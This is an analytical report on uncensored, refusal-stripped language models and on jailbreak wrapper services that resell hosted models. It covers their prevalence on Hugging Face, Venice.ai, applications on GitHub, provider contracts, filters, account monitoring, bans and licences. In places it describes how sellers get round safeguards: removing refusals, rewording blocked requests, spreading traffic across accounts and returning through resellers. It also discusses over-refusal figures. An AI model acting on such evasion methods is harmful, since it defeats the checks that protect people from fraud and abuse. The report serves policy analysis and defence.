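Lin's team counted any model that lacked safeguards, including base models that never had refusal training, such as Mistral-7B-v0.1 and GPT-J, the model behind the original WormGPT. Seven of the ten most downloaded models on the team's list are original releases from Mistral AI or EleutherAI, and they account for about 40 per cent of the list's downloads. Many people presumably downloaded them as ordinary starting points for research or products. ThreatDown would have skipped them, because their names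 contain none of its five words.

Copies explain most of the remaining difference. About three-quarters of the models on Lin's list (8,647) are compressed versions of others. Without them, the total falls to 2,951, much closer to the 3,471 originals that 10a Labs found eight months later.

Most of the remaining gap between 3,471 and ThreatDown's 6,644 exists because the studies covered different dates. ThreatDown counted 2,685 new models from March to June 2026, nearly all too late for 10a Labs to include. Adding these to the 3,471 gives 6,156, and merges and models from before 2024 could easily account for the other 488. The close match is partly luck, since the two teams used different search terms, but the studies don't contradict each other. By mid-2026, Hugging Face had between 6,000 and 7,000 distinct models that their publishers presented as uncensored, plus many thousands of copies.

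In May 2026, WYSU reported a similar number, more than 6,000, up from about 600 in 2024, but this covered only models produced with one particular technique. WYSU's figure probably includes copies, so its resemblance to ThreatDown's is a coincidence.

### Why downloads do not measure misuse

ThreatDown reported 22 million downloads under the heading "Millions of malicious models", but it found only 6,644 models. It identified them by name and didn't test how they behaved. The download count also doesn't mean that 22 million people downloaded them.

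According to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*, the site counts every request for certain files as a download, including requests that check a file without fetching it. Someone who copies a whole repository of compressed files adds several downloads at once. Hugging Face's *Publisher Analytics* confirms that the figures count repeated downloads by the same user separately. Sokhansanj adds that a program running on rented computers may fetch the model again each time it starts on a new one. A single developer with an automated system could therefore produce thousands of downloads.

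The counters have also had faults. In a forum thread, *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models* (2026), a user showed that the all-time download total for one DeepSeek model had fallen by nearly 700,000 in five days in June 2026. A Hugging Face employee replied that this was a known issue. ThreatDown used the separate 30-day counter in early July, so the fault may not have affected its figure.

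Download counts can also understate use. A seller can serve thousands of customers from a single download, and Hugging Face can't count copies that people get from ModelScope or from each other.

The evidence conflicts even on how much redistributors matter. Sokhansanj found that compressed models made up 47.5 per cent of repositories but only 10.1 per cent of downloads, which suggests that most users prefer the full versions. Yet in the same study, the account that tops 10a Labs' list of redistributors had 21.5 per cent of all downloads. If that account mainly publishes compressed models, the two download figures can't both be right. The program that identified compressed models relied on labels and may have missed many that lacked them.

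All the repositories in Sokhansanj's study had a total of 43.1 million downloads, only slightly more than the 38.4 million for a single popular Qwen model of the ordinary kind. They made up less than half a per cent of the models on Hugging Face.

Even an accurate count of users wouldn't show how they used the models. WYSU cites reports of people using modified models to make pornography, and a claim in a pro-ISIS chat room that someone had used one to research explosives. It also describes lawful uses, such as cybersecurity research and simulations of terrorist attacks for police training.

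Publishers' descriptions give a rough idea of what the models are for. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* counted 3,446 models advertised for sexual or other adult role-play, 807 for unrestricted coding and 413 for offensive cybersecurity. Lin's team also searched three underground forums and found only 32 listings involving uncensored models. In some of these, experienced users explained how to build a free substitute for services like WormGPT, so one listing could have helped many readers. But most of the people who make these models seem to intend them for sexual content and fiction rather than hacking.

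ThreatDown argues that criminals will find it easy to choose a free model that no provider can monitor over GhostGPT, a malicious chatbot that costs $50 a week. The lack of monitoring is an advantage for anyone worried about the police. But services like Kriminal still find customers even though free modified models have been available for years, so some buyers evidently think better answers, or not having to run a model themselves, are worth paying for.

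## Venice.ai and the applications built on modified models

Venice.ai sells modified models under its own name and at published prices. Erik Voorhees, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange ShapeShift, launched it in 2024. Axios (2024) presented the launch as part of a fight between people who want free expression and those who want safe expression.

Venice is far larger than any of the criminal services whose sales are known. On 1 July 2026 it announced its first outside investment, $65 million at a valuation of $1 billion. GeekWire reports that it has about 45 employees and became profitable in the first quarter. Venice says it has more than 3.5 million registered users and processes 1.3 trillion tokens a month, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Many of those users may no longer use it, but even if only one in a hundred were active, that would be 35,000 people, compared with about 200 who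 paid for the original WormGPT.

Token use averages about 370,000 a month per registered user, or roughly 280,000 words. Few people exchange that much text with a chatbot, so developers' programs probably account for much of the traffic.

### The model Venice commissioned

Venice offered 144 models for text, images, video and audio when 10a Labs examined it. They included GPT, Claude and Gemini models, as well as several that Venice advertised as uncensored. One of these was a Chinese GLM model altered with a free tool that makes it easy to remove refusals.

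Venice commissioned its best-known uncensored model from Eric Hartford, who created the Dolphin family of modified models. He altered a Mistral model with 24 billion parameters. FriendliAI's *What is Dolphin Mistral 24B Venice Edition?* reproduces the developers' description, in which they say they wanted to make the most uncensored version of the Mistral model. Venice then made it the default for all its users, so anyone who opened the app without choosing a model got one that rarely refuses.

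OpenRouter's *New Privacy-Focused Provider Drop* advertises a refusal rate of 2.2 per cent for this model, compared with 71 per cent for Claude and 64 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. The test must have used questions chosen to provoke refusals, because few people would pay for an assistant that refused seven in ten ordinary requests. The figures suggest that the alteration worked, but they don't measure how often Claude refuses requests it should answer.

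The model's weights are public, and 10a Labs found 73 copies of it on Hugging Face, compared with an average of 2.4 for all original modified models. It also found 77 GitHub repositories that use this model or Venice's API, including chatbots, coding assistants, security tools and at least one WormGPT clone. Venice can cut off only the ones that use its API.

Venice's prices would suit a criminal reseller. OpenRouter's *Venice* (2025) lists the model at $0.20 per million input tokens and $0.90 per million output tokens. A message with 3,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens would cost about 0.15 cents, a quarter of the estimate for Kriminal's use of Grok. The seller would also have no jailbreak to maintain. But the model is much weaker, which may be why Kriminal's seller chose Grok.

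### Venice's reasons and rules

Venice says on a help page that anyone anywhere can use the service, that it records only users' email and IP addresses, and that it doesn't censor answers. In an interview with Chris (2025), Voorhees compared Venice's purpose to the separation of church and state, calling it a "separation of mind and state". When Chris asked how Venice balances free speech with ethical use, Voorhees objected that the question assumed a correct middle ground between them. Teana Baker-Taylor, Venice's chief operating officer, had argued in *The Future of AI* (2024) that a few powerful companies could become the arbiters of truth.

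Venice's *Introduction* to its API promises text and image generation "without restrictive content policies", but the restrictions depend on the model. Venice's 2025 documentation says its image editor ran on a model that blocks explicit sexual images, sexualised images of minors, and real-world violence. Venice's *Why are my videos being blocked?* attributes the blocking to the companies that made the models, and names OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo as particularly strict.

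The 2025 documentation also said that Venice used only open-source models. Venice now also earns money from closed models, so some of its customers are paying to use models with the safeguards it criticises.

For text, Venice adds a default system prompt meant to keep answers uncensored, and developers can switch it off. In a post on Venice's feedback forum, *"Removing the system prompt" does not completely remove venice.ai's system prompt*, an anonymous user complained that some hidden instructions remain. The user said these forbid sexual content involving minors and tell the model to deny requests that involve or incite violence. One user's account is weak evidence, especially since models can misreport their own instructions. But it is consistent with Venice president Jesse Proudman's statement to GeekWire that the service has some safeguards against abuse and illegal activity.

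Other users want more filtering. A request titled *Expanding "Safe Venice" Mode to Include LLM Inputs/Outputs* says that the service's safe mode hides adult images but does not filter text, and asks for adjustable limits on both.

### What developers build

Venice is one of many ways to use a modified model without installing it. 10a Labs searched GitHub, the largest site for sharing program code, and narrowed 44,705 candidate repositories to 1,643 applications that use or recommend uncensored models. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* had earlier examined GitHub and commercial websites.

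| Applications | Who or what sorted them | Most common uses | Counted as malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,643 GitHub projects (10a Labs) | A language model, with no human check | General chatbots 37%; security tools 16%; document processing 16% | 411 (25%) |
| 229 GitHub projects (*Consiglieres in the Shadow*) | Two security professionals | Uncensored chat, mostly run on the user's own computer | 14 (6%) |
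| 52 web applications (*Consiglieres in the Shadow*) | A language model, then people | Adult role-play 37; uncensored chat 15; hacking and malicious code 10; adult storytelling 8 | 43 (83%) |

Some web applications offer more than one kind of service, so their counts add up to more than 52.

The three percentages differ so much partly because the teams meant different things by "malicious". 10a Labs counted projects as "explicitly malicious" if they were for hacking, fraud or malware, or were designed for content that specifically exploits the lack of safeguards. It called the other 1,232 projects "ambiguous", so none counted as harmless. A program that summarises documents would be "ambiguous" if its developer had picked an uncensored model.

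The "explicitly malicious" group may also include legitimate work. The 1,643 projects include 257 cybersecurity tools, and companies hire people to test their systems by attacking them with tools like these. Only nine projects were dedicated malware generators. A language model classifying projects by their descriptions will often fail to distinguish a professional's testing tool from a criminal's, particularly when hobbyists give their projects menacing names.

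*Consiglieres in the Shadow* counts sexual role-play and storytelling as malicious services, although written pornography for adults is legal in many countries. This explains why 43 of its 52 web applications count as malicious when only 10 offered help with hacking or malicious code. All 14 of its malicious GitHub projects were for role-play or storytelling rather than hacking. The researchers searched GitHub only for model names, whereas 10a Labs also used 37 terms for kinds of application, which would have turned up more hacking tools. 10a Labs also searched later, when there were more projects to find.

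Most of the 1,643 projects attract little attention. They have about 11,600 stars in total, an average of seven each. GitHub users give stars to projects they like or want to find again. One user published a "master hacker" assistant with 201 stars and a malware generator with 25, both running on the same Dolphin model. 10a Labs notes that projects like these contain no new model. Their developers supply the malicious part through instructions, connected tools and interface design, which together make a ready-made kit that others can copy.

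Ease of installation seems to matter more to the growth of these applications than the number of modified models available. Developers published about 30 applications a month in mid-2024 and between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. The acceleration began in mid-2025, several months before the automated tool sharply increased the supply of modified models. 10a Labs links the acceleration to Ollama, a popular program and model library that can install a model with one command. Ollama appears in the instructions of 43 per cent of the projects, while 14 per cent mention downloading directly from Hugging Face. Dolphin models, which Ollama's library carries, power 30 per cent of the projects. But the timing doesn't prove that Ollama caused the growth, since coding assistants were also making it easier to write applications of every kind.

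In the website study, researchers started with 853 web applications advertised as uncensored, narrowed these to 188, and identified models behind 65. They confirmed that 52 of these used uncensored open-weight models. About 71 per cent of the 52 also offered closed models or open ones with their safeguards intact, so Venice's mixed catalogue is normal for this market. Nineteen charged a subscription, 18 sold credits and 15 were free. About half used a model whose licence forbade commercial use.

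One erotic role-play service in the study had more than 14,000 active users, according to its Discord server, and charged $19.99 to $99.99 a month. It renamed its two Dolphin models, which hid their origin from customers. The researchers describe many of its users as paying but found only 183 accounts that mentioned buying a membership. That is a minimum, because most subscribers have no reason to announce it. At the lowest price, 183 simultaneous subscriptions would bring in about $3,700 a month.

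### Subscriptions and agents

Some companies sell modified models to businesses. *AI Safety Removal Service Sells for $20 a Month* (Mills, 2026) reports on one such service. On its website, *Unrestricted AI API + Enterprise Policy Gateway*, the seller offers access to models it has altered, including GLM-5.3, the Chinese model whose modified copy Hugging Face removed in October. It aims the service at security testers, content moderators, researchers and defence contractors. Customers can set their own rules for what the model may do and keep a log of its use. The customer therefore decides which safeguards apply, and may have good reasons to want strict ones or none.

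Other sellers appear to resell these models. Orrevan's *Private Intelligence* sells ten uncensored models by the token, without a subscription. The one it labels "Strongest" has the same name as the altered GLM-5.3 on the first seller's site. If they are the same product, a buyer is two companies away from whoever altered the model and three from the Chinese developer. *Uncensored AI Chat*, the website of a third service, advertises 128 models, but only 15 are uncensored.

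Developers can also connect unrestricted models to agents. OpenClaw's *Venice AI* describes a ready-made plug-in for OpenClaw, a platform for running agents. The plug-in offers Venice's uncensored model alongside Claude, GPT and others, and OpenClaw presents the connection as a privacy feature. Base's *Venice AI Plugin* lets an agent pay Venice from a cryptocurrency wallet instead of using an API key, though the agent's owner has to approve the sign-in and top-ups.

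Neither plug-in is designed for crime. But an agent's model makes many decisions during a task, and a model trained to refuse can stop at any of them. With a model that rarely refuses, the owner has to rely on limits in the surrounding software, such as which files the agent can open and which actions need approval.

The sites that distribute these models do little advance screening. According to *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Hugging Face acts on uncensored models only when users report them. Users are more likely to report a model that its publisher openly advertises for cyberattacks than one that a developer quietly chooses for an agent.

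### The arguments over unrestricted models

Proudman's main argument is privacy. People now ask chatbots about their health, legal problems and relationships, and he told GeekWire that a breach, a disgruntled employee or a subpoena could expose everything they wrote if the company stored it.

Customers have to trust Venice to keep its privacy promises. Users in a privacy forum's thread, *What is your opinion about*, doubted its claims and pointed out that people can run small models on their own computers. The privacy promise is also weaker for some models. According to OpenClaw, when a customer chooses Claude or GPT, Venice removes identifying data and forwards the request, so the upstream provider still receives the text, including the customer's name if it appears there. OpenClaw's page lists Grok under both the private and the forwarded models.

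But the need for privacy doesn't justify removing refusals. Venice also runs ordinary open-weight models without logging conversations, and these protect a patient's questions just as well as the modified ones do. The lack of records also makes misuse harder to investigate. Google could investigate Xanthorox because it could examine how its own models were being used. If Venice's description is accurate, the company could tell the police which email address belonged to an account, but not what the person had asked.

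The argument from fiction addresses refusals more directly. Novelists write about murder, abuse and sex, and a model that declines these subjects is a poor assistant. Demand is clearly high, since 37 of the 52 web applications offered adult role-play. Some of the worst documented abuse also occurs in these role-play services. Creators on the $19.99 service had published characters for sexual conversations about children. When the service began removing these, some creators described an adult woman playing a small child instead. A narrow ban on such material would not affect most novelists, but this example shows that a service has to keep enforcing it.

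Security testers need working attack code, and a model that refuses every such request slows them down. The 257 security tools on GitHub suggest that many people want this help, but they don't show how many of those people are professionals. Anthropic checks who a user is and then lifts certain filters, which gives verified professionals most of what they need without giving it to everyone. This works less well for students, hobbyists and small companies that can't easily prove their purpose. An unrestricted model is most useful to these users, and it is also useful to unskilled criminals for the same reason.

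Complaints about needless refusals are common, but the evidence from sellers is poor. A refusal rate of 71 per cent could mean that Claude is far too cautious or that the test consisted mostly of requests for malware. A fair test would count refusals of harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process, and report refusals of harmful requests separately. If mainstream models rarely refused the harmless requests, the practical case for modified models would be much weaker, though some people would still object to refusals on principle.

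404 Media's *Andreessen Horowitz Funds ‘Uncensored’ AI* reports Hartford's view that a model on his own computer should do what he wants. The developers of Venice's model add a commercial version of this argument. They complain that large providers can break their customers' products by withdrawing models, as OpenAI did with the Davinci models, or changing system prompts. Any open-weight model solves this problem, even with its refusals intact. Removing refusals instead overrides the original developer's decisions about which questions the model should decline.

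The ownership argument is much stronger for someone running a model at home than for someone using a hosted service. Venice's customers don't own the computers, and Venice chooses the default model and writes the system prompt. Customers have exchanged one company's judgement for another's, although Venice restricts them less.

404 Media's main concern was harm to the user. Its reporters found that an uncensored model backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz would readily explain how to commit suicide, and that it also gave broad plans for rounding up minorities for deportation. The availability of such information in search engines and books is a reasonable defence when the user is writing a thriller. It is less convincing when the user is in crisis, because a chatbot can continue the conversation and respond to their doubts, and a refusal might be the only thing that directs them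 to help. The reporters' test did not measure how often people in danger ask such questions or what they do afterwards.

In *Dolphin 2.6 Mistral 7b*, the description of an earlier model, Hartford warns that the model will comply even with unethical requests, and advises developers to add their own "alignment layer" before offering it as a service. A hosted service can do this with external filters, using different settings for anonymous visitors and verified security companies. It could also count what the filters block without storing any conversations, which would give outsiders some evidence of how well the filters work. Adding filters would make Venice less appealing to customers who want no limits, and some of them could move to one of the 73 public copies of its model, which the filters would not cover.

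## What the provider of a hosted model can enforce

The strongest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI run only on computers that the provider or a business partner controls, unlike the public copies of Venice's model. That provider or partner can always block a request, investigate a customer or close an account. Mistral also sells hosted access, but anyone can download some of its models.

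### What the contracts forbid

A seller who adds a jailbreak to a hosted model and resells the answers usually breaks the provider's rules at least twice. OpenAI bans "circumventing our safeguards" in the usage policies that took effect on 20 November 2026. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids jailbreaking without its permission, and Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) forbids getting around its filters, for example by manipulating a model. xAI, now called SpaceXSI, allows jailbreaking only by official testers or people with written consent, under an *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) in force since 14 August.

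Mistral AI's *Usage Policy* (2025) bans phishing and scams but does not mention jailbreaks. ConductAtlas' *Provision record* quotes a different version of the policy that bans circumventing "AI safety filters", so Mistral has apparently added or dropped that clause. Customers who get Mistral's models through a cloud company or reseller accept its *Partner-served deployment terms* (2026), which forbid bypassing moderation.

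Most of the rules on resale and on developers' own users are in the contracts developers accept. These include Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, OpenAI's May 2025 services agreement, Google's general API terms (2021), an undated xAI business contract, and Mistral AI's *Additional Terms*.

| Provider | Jailbreaking | Resale | Developer's duty towards its users |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Forbids it | Forbids reselling accounts or trading API keys; services that pass on direct model access need approval | Answers for everything users do through its application |
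| Anthropic | Forbids it without permission | Forbids it without approval, including resale of consumer subscriptions | Answers for all activity on its account; must help Anthropic verify its identity and use |
| Google | Forbids it | Forbids sublicensing, or offering others a product that works much like the API | Must require users to follow the rules, and must not knowingly help them break the rules |
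| SpaceXSI (xAI) | Forbids it without written consent | Forbids reselling the service or its answers | Must not let third parties break the contract's general restrictions |
| Mistral AI | Forbids bypassing moderation in partner contracts | Partner customers need consent to distribute a model as a standalone product | Must report prohibited content that it identifies |

xAI's rules fit Kriminal especially well. They forbid running a website that sells rule-breaking answers from xAI's models, and presenting xAI's service as one's own. ThreatDown published its analysis of Kriminal five days after this version took effect, so xAI already had every contractual reason it needed to close the seller's account.

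Requiring developers to police their own users helps the provider even when a developer sells forbidden answers and won't comply, because the provider can act without working out who wrote a particular request. Anthropic can suspend a developer if any of the developer's users breaks the rules. OpenAI can ask a developer to suspend a user's account, and can suspend it itself if the developer doesn't. Google's terms let it use a developer's application to check for problems, so it already has permission to make the kind of test purchase that could identify a storefront's account.

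The contracts also require developers to cover claims against OpenAI or Anthropic that result from breaking the rules. OpenAI promises to protect API customers against copyright claims over the model's answers, but its *Service Terms* withdraw that protection if a customer or its users disabled or ignored safety features. These terms matter to a company with assets and a reputation, but a pseudonymous seller who takes payment in cryptocurrency has little to lose except the account.

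### External filters

External filters keep running after a jailbreak has defeated a model's refusal training. They work best when the text itself reveals the harm, as in a request for help making a nerve agent. Phishing emails are harder to recognise because they look like ordinary messages from a bank, and attack code is harder to judge because a security tester may need the same code as a criminal.

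Safeguards harm honest users mostly by wrongly blocking their requests, and providers reduce this harm by making exceptions. Anthropic makes exceptions for verified users, including through programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences. It also states that a blocked request doesn't by itself mean the user broke a rule. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2024) let developers lower safety settings if their product needed it, though Google could review the result. Mistral's partner terms let customers switch off some output filters, but make them solely responsible for what the model then produces.

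When a filter blocks a seller's requests, the seller can reword them or send requests on those subjects to another model. Providers admit that some attempts will succeed. Anthropic said in January 2026 that "no AI systems currently on the market have perfectly robust defenses", according to SiliconANGLE's article on Kriminal. In the same article, Varadarajan of Acalvio called safeguards "a control with an acknowledged failure rate".

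Newer filters have nevertheless made jailbreaks much harder to find. In early 2025, Anthropic published tests of filters it had trained on written rules about allowed and forbidden content. Of 10,000 machine-written jailbreak attempts, 86 per cent succeeded without the filters and 4.4 per cent with them. The filters increased the computing required by almost 24 per cent and the refusal rate for ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points. Anthropic's January 2026 version increased the computing required by about 1 per cent and wrongly refused about one ordinary request in 2,000.

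A wrapper seller needs only one jailbreak that works repeatedly, so a success rate per attempt is not the best measure for wrappers. A public challenge that Anthropic ran in February 2025 came closer to testing whether people can find such a jailbreak. The 339 participants spent an estimated 3,700 hours trying to get past the filters. Four of them passed all eight levels, but only one used a single jailbreak that worked on every level. The combined effort came to more than 900 hours for each person who passed all eight. A business as small as Kriminal could hardly put in that much work every time a jailbreak stopped working.

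Anthropic ran these tests itself, and the filters mainly protected against help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Kriminal's buyers want dossiers, attack code and false identities. Anthropic now has real-time filters for cybersecurity as well, but it is still difficult to tell a tester from a criminal. The evidence that filters make misuse harder is therefore strong for the most dangerous subjects but much weaker for the ordinary fraud that most wrappers advertise.

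### Finding a wrapper among a million accounts

Account monitoring can recognise a seller even when each request gets past the filters, because a wrapper sends the same hidden instructions with requests from many unrelated people. Google's *Abuse monitoring* describes automated scans of Gemini API traffic, followed by a manual review if a project keeps looking suspicious. Google stores prompts, context and answers for 55 days for this purpose. Ansari's figure of 90 days for Google's standard tier may refer to a different service.

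The main difficulty is that wrappers are probably rare. Suppose 100 of a provider's one million accounts are wrappers, and its detector catches 95 per cent of them and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the other accounts. These numbers are invented, but a detector this accurate would be very good.

It finds 95 wrappers and misses five. It also flags 0.1 per cent of the 999,900 other accounts, or about 1,000. The list therefore contains about 1,095 accounts, and the proportion of wrappers on it is:

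95 ÷ (95 + 1,000) ≈ 8.7 per cent

Fewer than one in eleven flagged accounts belongs to a wrapper, so if the provider automatically banned every flagged account, it would close more than ten honest customers' accounts for each wrapper it stopped.

Catching more wrappers would barely improve the list. Even if the detector found all 100, they would make up only 9.1 per cent of it. Reducing false alarms would help much more. If the detector wrongly flagged only 0.01 per cent of honest accounts, the list would shrink to about 195 accounts, nearly half of them wrappers. The share of wrappers would be about the same if the false-alarm rate stayed at 0.1 per cent but the provider had 1,000 wrappers instead of 100. A provider therefore needs at least a rough estimate of how common wrappers are before it can decide how far to trust its detector.

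A detector like this is better for choosing which accounts to review than which to ban. If a reviewer needed 15 minutes for each account, the 1,095 accounts would take about 274 hours, or seven weeks of work for one person. A provider with a million customers can afford that. During the review, the provider could limit how fast the flagged accounts can send requests, which would hurt an honest business much less than losing access.

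Automatic bans make more sense when they rely on evidence that honest customers almost never produce, such as the full system prompt of a known criminal service, including its brand name. The sender could still be a security researcher testing how models respond to the prompt, so the provider would need an appeal process.

Honest customers lose some privacy when a provider monitors use, because employees may read their prompts after a false alarm. Sellers can avoid detection by changing their instructions or spreading their traffic over many accounts so each account looks ordinary.

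### Warnings and bans

Providers used to disclose little about how they responded to violations. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) reports on a 2023 review of ten leading developers. All ten published their restrictions, but only three disclosed how they enforced them, and only two gave users any justification when they took enforcement action.

Google now publishes the steps it may take against Gemini API customers: emailing them, limiting their use, suspending them temporarily or, as a last resort, closing their access permanently. Anthropic may warn customers, slow their access, suspend them or cut them off.

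A warning is useful to a developer who has made a mistake, but it gives a dishonest seller time to prepare a replacement account. The contracts therefore let providers act faster when necessary. Google can suspend API access without notice if it reasonably believes a developer has broken the terms, and OpenAI can do the same when it reasonably needs to. Anthropic normally has to give 30 days' notice and a chance to fix a serious breach before it ends a contract, but it can suspend access in the meantime.

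Mistaken bans can do serious harm. A company may lose the model its product depends on, and a permanent closure by Google can also cut off the company's other Google services. For ordinary users, repeated violations may lead to restrictions on their Google accounts, which many people also use for email, according to Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*. Google lets both companies and ordinary users appeal.

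A banned seller can return under another name, through someone else's account or with a stolen key. Anthropic forbids opening a new account to avoid a ban or giving a banned person access through an existing one. These rules give Anthropic grounds to ban a returning seller again, but it must first recognise the seller.

Providers' threat reports describe bans on both individual criminals and large networks. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that it had banned the account of someone who used Claude to develop ransomware, which they sold on forums for $400 to $1,200. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that it had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024, though many ran scams or propaganda campaigns rather than reselling access. Google's action against Xanthorox, a single seller, is closer to the usual wrapper case.

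The largest reselling operation became public because of a different kind of abuse. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of copying Claude's abilities through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. Anthropic said such companies get access through commercial resellers, and that one reseller's network had run more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. The network mixed the requests used for copying with those of other customers, and it replaced the accounts Anthropic banned with new ones.

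The 16 million exchanges average fewer than 700 per account, which many ordinary customers would exceed. The AI companies wanted training material for their own models rather than forbidden answers, but a jailbreak seller could buy access from the same kind of reseller. Banning accounts one at a time would do little to such a network unless Anthropic could recognise what the accounts had in common.

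In January 2026, Anthropic also blocked outside tools disguised as Claude Code, its programming assistant. Such tools can let people use a consumer subscription in place of the API. Anthropic's rules now specifically forbid resellers from doing this. The block affected everyone using those tools at once, including many hobbyists and programmers with no criminal purpose.

These reports cover only the cases that providers chose to publish, so they can't show what proportion of wrappers providers find or how many banned sellers return. Outsiders have sometimes found what providers missed, as researchers did in the GPT Store. Providers could improve their reports by counting wrappers separately and stating how long each had operated before the ban.

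### Identity checks

Bans are more effective when a new account is hard to get. In April 2025, OpenAI introduced identity checks for organisations that want to use some of its more advanced models through the API. Someone at the organisation has to show a government-issued document, and each document can verify only one organisation every 90 days. A seller who loses a verified account therefore has to wait up to three months or find another person's document. Requiring a separate document for each account would also have made the reseller's network of 20,000 accounts harder to build.

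Anthropic's contract requires developers to cooperate with reasonable requests to verify who they are and how they use the service, so Anthropic can check a flagged account without demanding documents from everyone. In the example with 1,095 flagged accounts, such a request would take most honest companies a little time to answer, but many sellers would probably abandon the account.

Identity checks also exclude some honest people. They may live in a country whose documents the provider doesn't accept, have no suitable document, or have good reasons not to give a copy to an AI company. The checks may also delay a small developer for days, while a large company's legal department handles the same request routinely.

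Sellers can get past identity checks by paying someone else to take them or by using stolen documents. Stolen API keys are a more serious weakness because they belong to customers who have already passed. The keys in Microsoft's lawsuit belonged to real companies, so checking those companies' identities would not have stopped the thieves. Giving verified customers access with fewer filters also creates a new target, since a key stolen from a verified security company could be worth more to a criminal than an ordinary one.

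### Contracts with cloud and routing companies

A seller can also return through another company that offers the same model. A provider can reduce that risk by requiring its partners to apply its rules. Microsoft passes on xAI's usage policy to customers who use Grok through Microsoft's cloud service. For certain Llama models, Microsoft's terms also give Meta the right to enforce some conditions directly against Microsoft's customers.

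A company's right to enforce a rule is of limited use if it can't see who is breaking it. When customers use Mistral's models on a partner's computers, Mistral has no access to their data except what they include in a support request. Only the partner could then notice a jailbreak. Cloud companies can look for them. Google Cloud's *Abuse monitoring*, for example, describes automated classifiers that check customers' use of its AI services for violations.

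OpenAI now requires prior approval for services that pass on direct model access, but not for ordinary developers. It once reviewed individual applications too. In October 2022 it stopped making developers wait for approval, and on 9 November, three weeks before it released ChatGPT, it stopped requiring them to register their applications. It relied on automated and manual monitoring instead.

The approval requirement lets OpenAI ask a routing company how it identifies customers, responds to complaints and keeps banned sellers out. It also creates work for honest intermediaries, and new ones may struggle to compete with established companies that already have approval. A storefront with its own chatbot might claim the exemption for applications that merely use a model in one of their features, but its case would be much weaker if it also sold an API, as Kriminal does.

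A banned seller can regain access through an intermediary with looser controls, which is easier if providers and routing companies don't tell each other whom they have banned. OpenAI's services agreement lets it disclose information about abusive content after it suspends or ends a customer's access, if the law requires disclosure or if disclosure is reasonably necessary to protect its services or other people. That could let OpenAI warn another provider about a seller, but the warning would help only if the seller's next account had something recognisable in common with the last.

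The provider has even less control when a partner delivers the model to the customer's own computers. Mistral's terms for customers who buy through resellers allow it one audit a year, by an outside company and with 30 business days' notice. Mistral also marks each copy of the weights it supplies under these contracts so it can trace a leak, but the mark doesn't let it see or switch off the copy.

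## What a developer can enforce after releasing weights

A developer that posts a model's weights publicly gives up most of the controls a provider has over a hosted model. Anyone can run the model without an account, so the developer cannot monitor traffic or cut off access. It can still attach a licence to the weights, ask websites to remove copies that break the licence, and try to train a model whose safeguards are hard to remove. Governments can also impose duties and penalties on people who alter models or sell them.

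### What the licences allow

A licence lets people copy and alter the weights, usually on conditions. Apache 2.0, a standard software licence, sets few conditions. Users may change the model, sell it and publish altered copies if they include the licence, keep the existing notices and mark the files they changed. The licence doesn't limit what anyone uses the model for, and the developer can't later withdraw it from people who follow its terms.

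Meta's own licence for Llama lets people alter and share the model, but they have to follow a use policy that forbids purposes such as fraud and writing malicious code. Since Llama 3.2, the policy has also forbidden removing safety measures. Removing a newer Llama model's refusals therefore seems to break the licence even if nobody uses the result for harm. Google's terms for its earlier Gemma models were similar.

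| Licence | Altered copies | Limits on use | Removing refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apache 2.0, used for Gemma 4 | Allowed, with notices | None | Allowed |
| Meta's licence for Llama 3.2 and later | Allowed, on Meta's terms | Meta's use policy; the largest companies need separate permission | Apparently forbidden |
| Google's terms for earlier Gemma models | Allowed, if the terms go with them | Google's list of prohibited uses | Arguably forbidden, as a way around safety filters |
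| Creative Commons non-commercial licences | Usually allowed | No commercial use | Usually allowed |

Newer models increasingly come with permissive licences. In *Gemma 4* (2026), Google announced its switch to Apache 2.0 and said people had already made more than 100,000 variants of Gemma models. Earlier versions had a more restrictive licence, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemma 4 is now available with Apache 2.0 licensing*. In 2025, DeepSeek released its R1 model under the equally permissive MIT licence, and Alibaba released Qwen3 under Apache 2.0. Meta kept its own licence for Llama 4.

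Someone who publishes a version of Gemma 4 without refusals therefore breaks no term of its licence. Google may have given up little by allowing this. Gemma was the second most common Western base for the modified models that 10a Labs counted, in data collected before Gemma 4 came out, so the older terms had not prevented those copies. Dropping those terms makes Gemma easier for honest companies to adopt, because their lawyers no longer have to check each product against Google's list.

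### Who could sue over a breach

People break the licences. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* checked the terms of the 98 uncensored models behind 52 web applications and found that 25 of the models (25.5 per cent) had licences forbidding commercial use. Twenty-five of the applications used at least one of these models, and the researchers counted them all as violations. But 15 of the 52 applications were free, so some of those 25 applications may not have been commercial.

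The 25.5 per cent figure could also be too low. Another 21 models had licences like Llama's or Gemma's, which allow commercial use within limits, and the researchers didn't check whether the applications complied. An erotic role-play service built on Llama might break Meta's use policy without being counted. The researchers could not determine the licences of ten more models.

Whoever granted a licence would normally have to sue to enforce it. Two of the six non-commercial licences in the study come from Microsoft and Mistral AI, which can afford lawyers. The other four are Creative Commons licences, which hobbyists can attach to models they have altered. A hobbyist might object to a company making money from their work, but someone who has deliberately removed a model's refusals is unlikely to sue over its answers to harmful questions.

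A developer who sued would also face legal problems. Courts have not settled whether copyright protects model weights, which a computer produces during training. A claim for breach of contract avoids that question, but the developer must show that the defendant accepted the licence. This could be hard if the defendant got the model from a redistributor and never saw the original terms. Many publishers of modified models use pseudonyms, and a hobbyist who gave a model away has no profits to recover.

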